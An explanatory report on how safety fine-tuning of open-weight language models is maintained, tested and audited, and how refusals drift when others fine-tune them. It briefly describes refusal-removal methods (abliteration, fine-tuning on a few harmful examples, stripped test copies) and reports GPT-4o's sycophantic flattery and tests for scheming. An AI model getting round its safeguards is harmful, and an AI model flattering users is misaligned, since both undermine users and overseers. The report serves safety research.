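# Maintaining and auditing safety fine-tuning across open-weight model families and versions

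## What does it mean to maintain and audit safety fine-tuning?

An open-weight language model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma, is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Before release, developers usually train such a model to refuse requests for help with things such as violence, fraud and malicious code. This training, called safety fine-tuning, changes only the weights of the model being trained, so developers have to repeat it for each new version. Retraining a copy for another purpose, such as writing better code, may unintentionally weaken its refusals, an effect known as safety drift.

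Maintaining safety fine-tuning means keeping safe behaviour in place across open-weight model families and versions. Auditing it means finding out, often from the outside, what safety training a model has had and what that training did.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model starts as a large set of random numbers. During pretraining, a developer repeatedly adjusts those numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but has no consistent tendency to answer questions, let alone decline them.

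The Allen Institute for AI has published the whole training sequence for its Olmo 3 family, which makes it a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of selected material rich in mathematics and code, and then a stage on long documents. Everything after that is post-training, which turns the base model into an instruct model that follows some instructions and refuses others. Each set of weights saved during training is called a checkpoint.

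Post-training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects pairs of prompts and good responses and trains the model on them. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that this training uses the same next-token objective as pretraining. To teach refusal, the developer includes harmful prompts with a refusal as the response. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family, 89,642 of about 2.27 million SFT prompts, or just under 4%, came from three safety collections. Its developers reused the safety prompts from an earlier recipe, Tülu 3, and had another model, DeepSeek R1, write the responses.

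Preference training comes next. Here each prompt has two responses, a better one and a worse one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then has the language model write responses and adjusts it towards the ones that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and works on the pairs themselves. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the training minimizes

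−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] ),

where π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before the training, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the constraint. The quantity falls when the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻ more than the frozen copy did. For safety, y⁺ might be a refusal and y⁻ a harmful answer.

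Olmo 3's training ends with a stage of reinforcement learning in which much of the reward comes from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. The 7B model's safety score was 65.8 after SFT, 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after this last stage. The prompts for the last stage covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, so a model's safety behaviour can evidently shift in a stage that was not designed around safety. This is one reason a developer cannot simply save "the safety part" of a training run and reuse it.

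Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction to it needs about 131,000. The developer can store the correction as a separate file, called a LoRA adapter, and attach or detach it. Full fine-tuning produces no such file, but anyone who has both checkpoints can subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the weight difference, which is as large as the model itself.

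### How researchers measure refusals

XSTest is a widely used set of 450 test prompts, 250 safe and 200 unsafe (*Safety for Whom?*, 2026). Many of the safe prompts use alarming words in an innocent sense, such as "kill a process" (*CourtGuard*, 2026). *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports how two models responded to an XSTest prompt asking for arguments in favour of letting a pregnant woman's partner make decisions for her. Llama-3-8B answered, "I cannot provide a response that suggests or promotes the idea". DeepSeek-R1-7B began with "Certainly!" and gave a structured list of benefits, starting with emotional support. Llama-3-8B also refused a request for guidance on a website about free speech, saying, "I cannot create a website that features debatable content."

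Safety training should make a model refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones, so researchers track two rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with, so a lower figure is safer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Across 21 open-weight models, Al Hasan and Biswas found practically no correlation between the two (r = −0.03). On the OR-Bench test set, Llama-3-8B complied with 0.3% of harmful prompts and refused 11.1% of harmless ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 29.7% and refused 0.3%. Airavata, a model for Hindi, did badly on both measures, complying with 11.7% of harmful prompts and refusing 40.7% of harmless ones.

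More recent models still differ in this way. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) builds matched pairs of prompts by removing the dangerous words from a harmful request, translating the remaining template, and filling the gaps with either harmful or harmless terms. The pairs can be used for testing or training, since the two requests have the same form but call for opposite responses. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with none of 200 harmful English requests but refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts across 60 languages. Google's Gemma 4 31B complied with 6.5% of the harmful requests and refused 3.2% of the harmless ones. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels in a sample, so the over-refusal figures are probably too high. The Olmo 3.1 32B instruct model refused all the harmful English requests but complied with 13.7% of the translated ones,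 so testing it only in English would have missed these failures.

Over-refusals and harmful answers are harder to count than their definitions suggest. A refusal of a harmless question is safe content, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, so a classifier that looks for unsafe text will miss the over-refusal. To measure ASR, researchers mostly ask other language models to judge the answers, and the judges disagree. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) had three models label about 280,000 responses, and the three agreed on about 22% of them. For some groups of models, the majority verdict showed a gain in safety where a single judge showed a loss. Al Hasan and Biswas found that over-refusal figures were stable from judge to judge, while harmful-compliance figures were much less so. A difference of a point or two in ASR between two models therefore means little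 unless the same judges scored both, and it may mean little even then.

### Families, versions and derivatives

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and a name. A version is a later release within the family, such as Llama 3.1 or Llama 3.2. A derivative is a model that someone makes by changing the weights of an existing one, usually through fine-tuning. A model's lineage is the record of which models it came from.

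One small branch of the Llama family shows how quickly derivative models multiply. In September 2024, Meta published Llama-3.2-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters, and an instruct model of the same size. By January 2026, the hosting platform Hugging Face listed 845 fine-tunes and 617 adapters for the base model alone. Han and Takahashi examined several derivatives from this branch, including the following.

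| Checkpoint | What it is | Purpose of the training or change | Dataset named by the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Meta's base model | Predicting text | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Meta's instruct model | Following instructions, refusing harmful ones | – |
| Vikhr-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Derivative | Following instructions in Russian | GrandMaster-PRO-MAX |
| CyberXP_Agent_Llama_3.2_1B | Derivative | Assessing cyber threats | Cybersecurity-Dataset-v1 |
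| llama-3.2-1b-code-instruct | Derivative | Writing code | CodeAlpaca-20k |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Aegis-SFT-DPO | Derivative, stored as an adapter | Conversation, with content-safety data | Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-Dataset-2.0 |
| Abliterated-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Derivative | Removing refusals | None |

The maker of the last model edited the weights to suppress a safety direction, which is a direction in the model's internal activations that separates refusal from compliance. Han and Takahashi use the same idea to strengthen refusals instead.

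Hugging Face has separate fields for a model's parent and its successor. According to its *Hub documentation*, a publisher can name the parent in the base_model field and give the relation as "finetune", "adapter", "merge" or "quantized" (a compressed copy). If the publisher does not state the relation, the platform infers it. The new_version field links to the successor. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of models on the platform, uses "family tree" for the network of links between fine-tuned models and their parents, so its use of "family" includes other people's derivatives as well as the developer's own releases.

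A derivative's safety depends a good deal on which model it was fine-tuned from. The Hugging Face page for the Russian model, *Vikhr-Llama-3.2-1B-instruct*, lists Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the starting point, so this derivative began with Meta's refusals in place. The names of the code model and the Aegis model don't show which parent they had. Han and Takahashi measured how far one weight matrix in each derivative lies from the same matrix in the instruct model. The Russian model differs by 2.4%. The code model and the Aegis model each differ by 18.3%, exactly as much as Meta's base model does. Both therefore probably descend from the base model and never had the instruct model's safety training. If so, any safety they lack compared with the instruct model is not drift.

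### Maintainability and auditability

A safety fine-tune is more maintainable when updating the safety behaviour and re-applying it to other models takes less data, computation, expertise and retesting. Auditability is how well an outsider can establish who changed a model, what they changed and what effect it had.

Updating means changing how an existing model handles some class of requests. The Olmo result is one reason to do this. A developer who learns that a model refuses harmful requests in English but complies when they are translated will want to train it on refusals in more languages, and then check that it has not begun to refuse harmless questions in those languages.

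Re-applying means bringing the same improvement to a different set of weights, such as the next version, a larger model in the family or derivatives that other people have already made. A developer may do this by running the training again or by transferring something smaller, such as a safety patch, which is a small, separately stored change that restores or strengthens safe behaviour in an existing model. If re-applying fails unnoticed, it can leave a safety regression, a case that the older version handled safely but the newer one does not.

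Inspecting means working out what a change did from the weights, the model's behaviour or its maker's documentation. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give the auditor's first questions as "What model is this?" and "What modifications has it undergone since its original ..." The answers are often missing from the documentation. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 derivatives of four small base models and kept the 1,298 whose model cards, the descriptions that publishers write, contained words related to fine-tuning or safety. They had a small language model read these cards, and it found a training dataset documented in 362, a safety intent or measure in 147, and task, method, data and safety together in only 65. The counts are approximate because a small model did the reading, but the filter had already removed the barest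 cards.

Reproducing a safety fine-tune means repeating it from the same starting checkpoint, with the same data and settings, and getting a model that behaves the same way. This requires the original developer to release more than inspection does. Ettinger and colleagues released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of Olmo 3, so an outsider can at least try to reproduce it. Most open-weight developers publish only the finished weights. Qwen 3 32B, as the Olmo team notes, has no public base model, so an outsider has no baseline for isolating the effect of its post-training.

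### How far the comparison with software goes

Some researchers propose patching language models as programmers patch software already in use. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that vendors release major versions only once or twice a year, which leaves customers with known safety gaps between releases. Their patch is a short prefix of trained vectors that the customer adds before every input, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The vendor first trains the prefix to imitate a safer reference model's answers, then applies DPO with the safer model's answers as preferred and the old model's as rejected. For Llama-2-7B, a prefix of 50 vectors is about 0.003% of the model's parameters. The comparison with software fits quite well, because the vendor can send out a small file that the customer installs without replacing the model.

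It fits less well after a faulty model has been released. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday the 27th that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault was flattery rather than a failure to refuse, but OpenAI could have withdrawn a faulty safety update the same way, because every copy of GPT-4o in use ran on servers it controlled.

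OpenAI has no such route for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune the released models to get around refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month. OpenAI could take down the official copy or publish a better one, but people who already have the old weights can keep using and sharing them.

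Part of this contrast also applies to other software. A website's operator can undo a change overnight, but no one can recall a program from the computers of people who have downloaded it. Downloaded software often has an update channel, though, and many users leave it on because they want the fixes. Open weights have no built-in equivalent. A person who wants a model without refusals can also leave off a prefix like the one Arif and colleagues propose, or switch off any other safeguard outside the weights.

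More fundamentally, people can read source code line by line but cannot read weights. A programmer who receives a patch to an open-source program can see which lines it changes and often tell what those lines do. Someone who has modified the program can check whether the patch conflicts with their own changes before merging the two. Hugging Face's *Vikhr-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct / model.safetensors*, the page for the Russian model's weights, shows a file size of 2.47 gigabytes, a hash and a notice that the file is too big to display. A user can compare hashes to confirm that two files are identical, but not to find out how they differ. Displaying the file would hardly help, since it contains more than a billion numbers, none of which stands for a rule such as "refuse to write malware". Safety patches are smaller but have the same problem. The 50-vector prefix for Llama-2-7B is about 200,000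 numbers, and a customer can learn what they do only by running the patched model on test prompts.

Open weights also have advantages for an auditor. Outsiders can keep the old and new checkpoints, run the same prompts on both for as long as they like, and compare the weights directly. Users of GPT-4o had no weights to examine after the sycophantic update, and OpenAI later conceded that it had said too little about the changes in its release notes. Its own tests had missed the sycophancy, for which it had no pre-release evaluation, and it released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

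## What does it cost to align and test every new release?

Anyone who wants to run the same prompts on an old and a new checkpoint has many to choose from. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in late 2026, including many that do not handle language. The total grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, or by about 2,500 models a day, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news summary of the platform's summer report.

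Whoever takes responsibility for one of these models needs safety data, computing power for training, test runs, and red-teamers, who deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Microsoft, NVIDIA and the American developer Thinking Machines have each described some of this work. They report how many examples, processors and prompts they used, or the kinds of test they ran, but not what it cost.

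### How many models need testing

华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% of models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the repositories, about 44,000 models, accounted for 99.2% of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, a total of 2,875 models, and found that they made up 49.6% of all downloads. An auditor who wants a shorter list of notable open models can start from Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index with 817 entries from 270 organisations.

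Testing only the developers' own releases would miss many of the models people run. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. The averages and percentages below are calculated from the totals in *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on the platform that counts derivatives by the organisation that published the original model.

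| Publisher of the base | Derivatives | Bases with derivatives | Average per base | Share that are adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 134,553 | 271 | 497 | 70% |
| Google | 74,703 | 350 | 213 | 52% |
| Meta | 38,818 | 72 | 539 | 34% |
| Mistral AI | 13,554 | 55 | 246 | 44% |
| DeepSeek | 7,439 | 68 | 109 | 28% |

"Base" here means any model that someone has built on, including instruct models. Google's row covers all its models, not only Gemma. In every row, a few popular models probably account for much of the total.

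Derivatives also have derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* maps the tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 146 derivatives and spans five generations. Only 18 of them come directly from IBM's model, and 13 of those are quantized copies. The other 128 descend from two fine-tunes. To reach most of the tree, a correction to Granite 3.1 would have to work on top of several rounds of other people's changes.

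Nobody has an exact count of derivatives, and the published figures for Qwen differ by more than a factor of two. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted over 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model tagged "Qwen". The platform's autumn report put the figure above 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, puts growth at 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. Even 113,000 derivatives are far more than a team could test by hand.

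Every few months, the original developers release new models that need aligning and testing. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) dates Qwen 2.5 to September 2024, Qwen 3 to April 2025 and Qwen3.5 to February 2026, and Alibaba followed these with Qwen3.8-27B in August. Meta released Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 between April and September 2024 and Llama 4 the following April. Google released Gemma 3 about eight months after Gemma 2. One version may also contain many models. Lambert and Brand count 66 in the Qwen3 family.

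Testing has to be quick to be of much use. Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. An audit that takes two months may therefore finish after many early users have replaced the model, although others will keep using it for years.

### Redoing another developer's post-training

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Two American companies soon redid part of its post-training, and their accounts indicate roughly how much data such work takes.

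Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 because its answers on topics sensitive in China followed Communist Party messaging. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects, used them to develop a multilingual censorship detector, and used the detector to collect 40,000 user prompts for training. The company then tested the new model, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, on more than 1,000 examples, with human annotators and language-model judges looking for evasive or sanitised answers. Perplexity was removing refusals, but a developer adding them for safety would have to do the same kinds of work.

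Microsoft built *MAI-DS-R1*, released in April 2025, to make R1 answer the censored questions and produce less harmful content. It used 110,000 safety and non-compliance examples from Tülu 3, the recipe that also supplied Olmo 3's safety prompts, and about 350,000 multilingual examples of its own on topics where people had reported bias. Microsoft used R1 itself to generate the reasoning and final answers for both sets.

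Tülu 3's prompts have thus served at least two unrelated models, which suggests that prompts are the easiest part of a safety fine-tune to reuse. The responses don't carry over as well, and the Olmo team and Microsoft both had DeepSeek R1 write new ones. In a safety recipe for open models, NVIDIA recommends that the target model or a close relative write the responses. A developer who follows that advice reuses the prompts for each new version but generates and checks the responses again.

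Microsoft tested MAI-DS-R1 on 3,300 prompts about censored topics in 11 languages, 320 harmful requests from the public HarmBench test set, and general benchmarks for knowledge, mathematics and code. Microsoft reports that the model reasoned about as well as R1 and produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776. The model card lists 99.3% of censored samples as "blocked", evidently a slip for "unblocked", since Microsoft defines the measure as the share of previously blocked questions that the model now answers.

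The general benchmarks showed that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at a set of mathematics problems in Chinese, which neither safety test would have caught. Perplexity had also checked mathematics and reasoning, but its checks either missed this drop or did not include that benchmark. A developer who changes how a model handles one class of requests has to retest skills that seem unrelated.

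The harm test was also rather small. Its 320 requests cover eight subject categories, an average of 40 each, so one answer changes a category's ASR by about 2.5 percentage points. A test of this size can show a large overall improvement, but it gives little information about a single category such as cybercrime.

Both companies started from the January 2025 release of R1. OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1* lists a later version, R1-0528, and by late 2026 DeepSeek had reached V4.1. Neither company's training changed these later models, so anyone who wanted Microsoft's improvements in R1-0528 would have to re-apply them. They could not start by editing DeepSeek's original post-training examples because, according to the OSAI Index, that data is undocumented apart from a statement that it includes 1.5 million instances.

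Such work may not stay useful for long. OpenRouter passes users' requests to companies that host models, and its *MAI DS R1* page shows that no provider has served the model since 12 December 2025, about eight months after its release. People can still download the weights, but few have the hardware to run a model with 671 billion parameters.

### What NVIDIA's recipe requires

NVIDIA's *Safety for Agentic AI* is for companies that want to adopt an open-weight model and align it with their own policies. A company first tests the model for harmful content and runs garak, an open-source program that automates many kinds of attack, against it. The company then fine-tunes the model on a blend of four datasets, tests it again and deploys it. While the model is in use, separate guardrail software screens its inputs and outputs.

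In NVIDIA's trial, an open-weight model's content-safety score rose from 88% to 94%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Its security score rose from 56% to 63%. The security score is the share of garak's attacks on which the model did better than average, so 63% doesn't mean the model resisted 63% of attacks. NVIDIA advises users to recheck accuracy on their own tasks after the training, which adds a separate round of tests for every company that uses the recipe.

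NVIDIA's minimum hardware is eight H100 or A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total. NVIDIA does not give a running time, so this can't be converted into a price. Larger models need more hardware. Microsoft published MAI-DS-R1 at two bytes per parameter, so its weights alone take up about 1,340 gigabytes and would not fit in the memory of NVIDIA's minimum machine. Full fine-tuning would need still more memory for the extra data it stores.

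A recipe also needs maintenance. This one depends on particular versions of NVIDIA's training software and particular judge models, and NVIDIA now marks it as deprecated. A company that built its safety process around the recipe will have to move to other tools, and scores from a new judge model may not be comparable with the old scores.

### Testing Inkling before release

The developer of a new model has to do more than an adopter because it can't withdraw the weights later. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes what the company did before releasing Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in 2026.

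The company's own tests had three parts. One tested what the models knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive hacking, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. Another covered misuse more broadly, including cases where the model could use software tools. The last paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio, so it could detect over-refusal as well as harmful answers.

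Four outside organisations also had early access. Scale AI looked for general violations of the company's policies. Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. A developer would have trouble keeping all four kinds of expertise in-house.

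Finally, to find out how dangerous both models would be without refusals, Thinking Machines fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests and ran them through the weapons and hacking tests. The company wrote that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" because anyone can strip it from an open-weight model. The copies gave no new help in either area and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. These results and those of the other tests led the company to conclude that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what such models already posed.

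This is a broad set of tests, but the account gives no scores, numbers of prompts or hours of work. A smaller developer could copy the list without knowing how much of each test is enough. The conclusion also depends on what people can already download. If every developer meets that standard with a model slightly more capable than the last, the overall risk may grow considerably even though no single release adds much. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

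For the next version, the company could reuse its prompts, fine-tuning data and arrangements with outside testers, but not the results, because the new model might know more or refuse less. The red-teamers would have to spend time testing it again.

### A family with 72 derivatives

To illustrate how the costs add up, suppose a developer has published three versions of a model in six sizes each, which makes 18 bases. Other people have made four fine-tunes of each base, or 72 derivatives in total. Four per base is far below the averages for Qwen and Meta, which are several hundred.

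An auditor wants to test all 72 derivatives on 12,538 prompts, the number in a test set from research on fine-tuned models. The derivatives will produce 72 × 12,538 = 902,736 responses. If three language models judge each response, as in Han and Takahashi's work, they will make 2,708,208 judgements.

Suppose the auditor finds a fault and the developer wants to repair all 72 derivatives. The developer could retrain each one, or extract a safety patch from each base and apply it to that base's four fine-tunes, if the patch works on them.

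| Work | Retraining every derivative | One patch per base |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs or patch extractions | 72 | 18 |
| Responses to generate afterwards | 902,736 | 902,736 |
| Judgements, with three judges | 2,708,208 | 2,708,208 |

Reusing the patch cuts the training work by three quarters but doesn't reduce the testing work. A patch extracted from a base model may act differently on a fine-tune whose weights have changed, so each patched derivative needs its own test. The developer also has to know which base model each derivative came from, and publishers often omit this.

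To measure how much the patch helped, the developer needs results for each derivative with and without it, which raises the total to about 1.8 million responses. When the developer releases a fourth version in the same six sizes and people make four fine-tunes of each size, the developer will need six more extractions and another 300,912 responses.

Language models can do nearly all of this without supervision, but people should check a sample of the judgements because judges often disagree. Reading 1% of the original 902,736 responses at one minute each would take about 150 hours.

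An auditor can reduce testing further by using fewer prompts. For a model with an ASR of 5%, a random sample of n prompts gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / n). The margin is about 0.4 percentage points with 12,538 prompts and about 1.9 with 500. Testing all 72 derivatives on 500 prompts would take 36,000 responses and would still expose a derivative that had lost most of its refusals, but it would miss smaller or more local failures. If the 500 prompts were spread over 17 languages, as in the Inkling tests, each language would get about 29, and a model with an ASR of 5% would fail on one or two of them. A sensible plan might be to screen every derivative with the short test and run the full test only on popular models and those with suspicious results.

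For some risks, the auditor may not have to test every derivative. Thinking Machines' stripped copies gave no new help with weapons or hacking, so a derivative of Inkling that loses its refusals by accident is unlikely to give any either. One worst-case study per base could therefore replace many separate tests of dangerous capabilities. This reasoning fails if someone fine-tunes the model on specialist material, such as virology papers, because the training may add knowledge that the stripped copy lacked. It also doesn't apply to harms that require no rare knowledge. A derivative can give dangerous advice to someone with an eating disorder using only common information, and the auditor has to test that derivative to find out whether it does.

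## Does safety survive when other people fine-tune the model?

Researchers have known since 2023 that harmless training can weaken a model's refusals. That year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, both of which normally refused harmful requests. According to a 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service, made a model far more willing to help with bombs and malware, although the examples covered neither subject. The brief also reports that fine-tuning on 10 to 100 examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful, but encouraged the model to do as users asked, broke its safeguards.

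Those examples were attacks, but Stanford HAI reports that fine-tuning on several popular datasets with no harmful purpose also made models answer significantly more harmful requests. Two of these were Alpaca and Dolly, collections of everyday instructions and answers that people use to make models more helpful. Later studies have found the same effect in many open-weight models, though some derivatives became safer.

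### Public derivatives of two small models

Han and Takahashi tested checkpoints that other people had already published, which are closer to what users download than models made for an experiment. They took models of one to two billion parameters released since September 2024 and ranked them by number of derivatives. They then hand-picked a varied set from the best-documented derivatives, including models for coding, calling software tools and cybersecurity, and a few that their makers had deliberately made less safe. They kept two lineages, comparing eight models with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four with Qwen3-1.7B.

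The test set has 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks, which Han and Takahashi group into four axes. Safety (4,239 prompts) covers harmful requests and attempts to trick the model into answering them. Cyber (4,162) covers requests for help with attacks on computer systems. Excess (2,137) covers harmless requests that a model may wrongly refuse, and General (2,000) tests knowledge and reasoning. About 60% of the prompts were used to build a safety patch, so the scores come from the other 40%. Each axis is scored from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The Safety score is 100 minus the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the benchmarks.

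The table shows how much each model's scores differ from its instruct model's, in percentage points. A minus sign under Excess means the model refuses more harmless requests.

| Model | Safety | Cyber | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compared with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct** | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Meta's base model) | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
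| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
| **Compared with Qwen3-1.7B** | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |

On average, the eight Llama models score 4.9 points lower on Safety than the instruct model. That overstates the drift, because one of the eight is Meta's base model, which came before the instruct training. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Judging by their weights, the Aegis and code models probably descend from the base model too, and excluding them as well leaves five models with an average loss of 0.9 points. Most of the Llama loss therefore comes from models that probably never had Meta's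 refusal training.

The Qwen derivatives gained 0.7 points of Safety on average, but individual results varied widely. Sushi-Coder lost 13.5 points, while Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained 18.5. That gain seems to come largely from refusing more requests of every kind, since the model's Excess score fell by nearly 30 points. The Russian model, Vikhr-Instruct, is a better example of a derivative that became safer, because it improved on both Safety and Cyber while refusing about as many harmless requests as before.

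The small Llama losses are only weak evidence that refusals survived. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 55.8 on Safety, so it already complied with about 44% of the harmful prompts. The "abliterated" model, whose maker tried to remove its refusals, scored only 1.9 points lower. Either the removal worked badly or the test can barely detect it in a model this small.

Han and Takahashi also tested four derivatives each of two larger models. The Llama-3.1-8B derivatives were on average 1.4 points better than their instruct model on Safety but 8.4 points worse on Cyber. The Qwen3.5-27B derivatives lost an average of 2.3 points on Safety and almost nothing on Cyber. None of these averages estimates the rate of drift across Hugging Face, because the researchers favoured well-documented models and chose them for variety.

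### The same training on four models

Public derivatives differ in their data, settings and starting points, so it is hard to tell what caused a particular loss of safety. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) removed much of this variation with SafeTune, a software library that includes a fixed recipe for fine-tuning a model on harmless data and measuring how its refusals change. They trained LoRA adapters for four instruct models on up to five kinds of data, for one epoch (one pass through the data).

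Fifteen of the 16 resulting checkpoints refused fewer harmful requests than the models they started from. The exception was Gemma trained on mathematics, whose refusal rate did not change. The table gives each instruct model's average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful prompts, then the change in percentage points after each kind of training.

| Instruct model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
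|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fine-tuning on mathematics did little damage to the safety of any of the models, and fine-tuning on the general instructions in Dolly did a lot to all of them. The effect of fine-tuning on code varied by model. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on harmful requests barely changed, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 78.1% to 13.6%. Knowing only that a derivative is "a coding model" is therefore not enough to tell how much safety it has lost.

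These losses are much larger than most of those Han and Takahashi found, though the two studies used different models, prompts and judges. The instruct models here also refused more at the start, so their refusal rates could fall further. Seth and colleagues used one recipe and one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), and they caution that longer training or full fine-tuning might change the pattern.

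### Medical, financial and customer-support models

Safety drift matters most where people rely on a specialised model's answers. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest audit of such models. It covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes and others the researchers trained themselves, and reports large changes in both directions. Models frequently improved on one safety test and got worse on another, so whether a model had become less safe often depended on the test.

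Other comparisons of medical models are mixed too. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that UltraMedical became consistently safer with medical training, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics built from Japanese conversations, scores two medical models and the Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8B model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32B model. The larger model lost more, so choosing a larger derivative doesn't by itself prevent a loss of safety.

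Fine-tuning on customer-support data can weaken safety as much as fine-tuning on medical data. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained several models on 5,000 real pairs of booking-support messages. The models strongly refused an average of 42.6% of harmful prompts before this training and less than 10% afterwards. Refusals fell most when the messages still contained customers' personal information, so removing names and addresses for privacy may also preserve slightly more safety.

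The language of the fine-tuning data also affects safety. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, researchers translated harmless data into nine languages and used it to fine-tune Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For some combinations of training and test language, compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold. General ability did not track these changes, so a model may still perform well at its job even though its safety has changed a lot.

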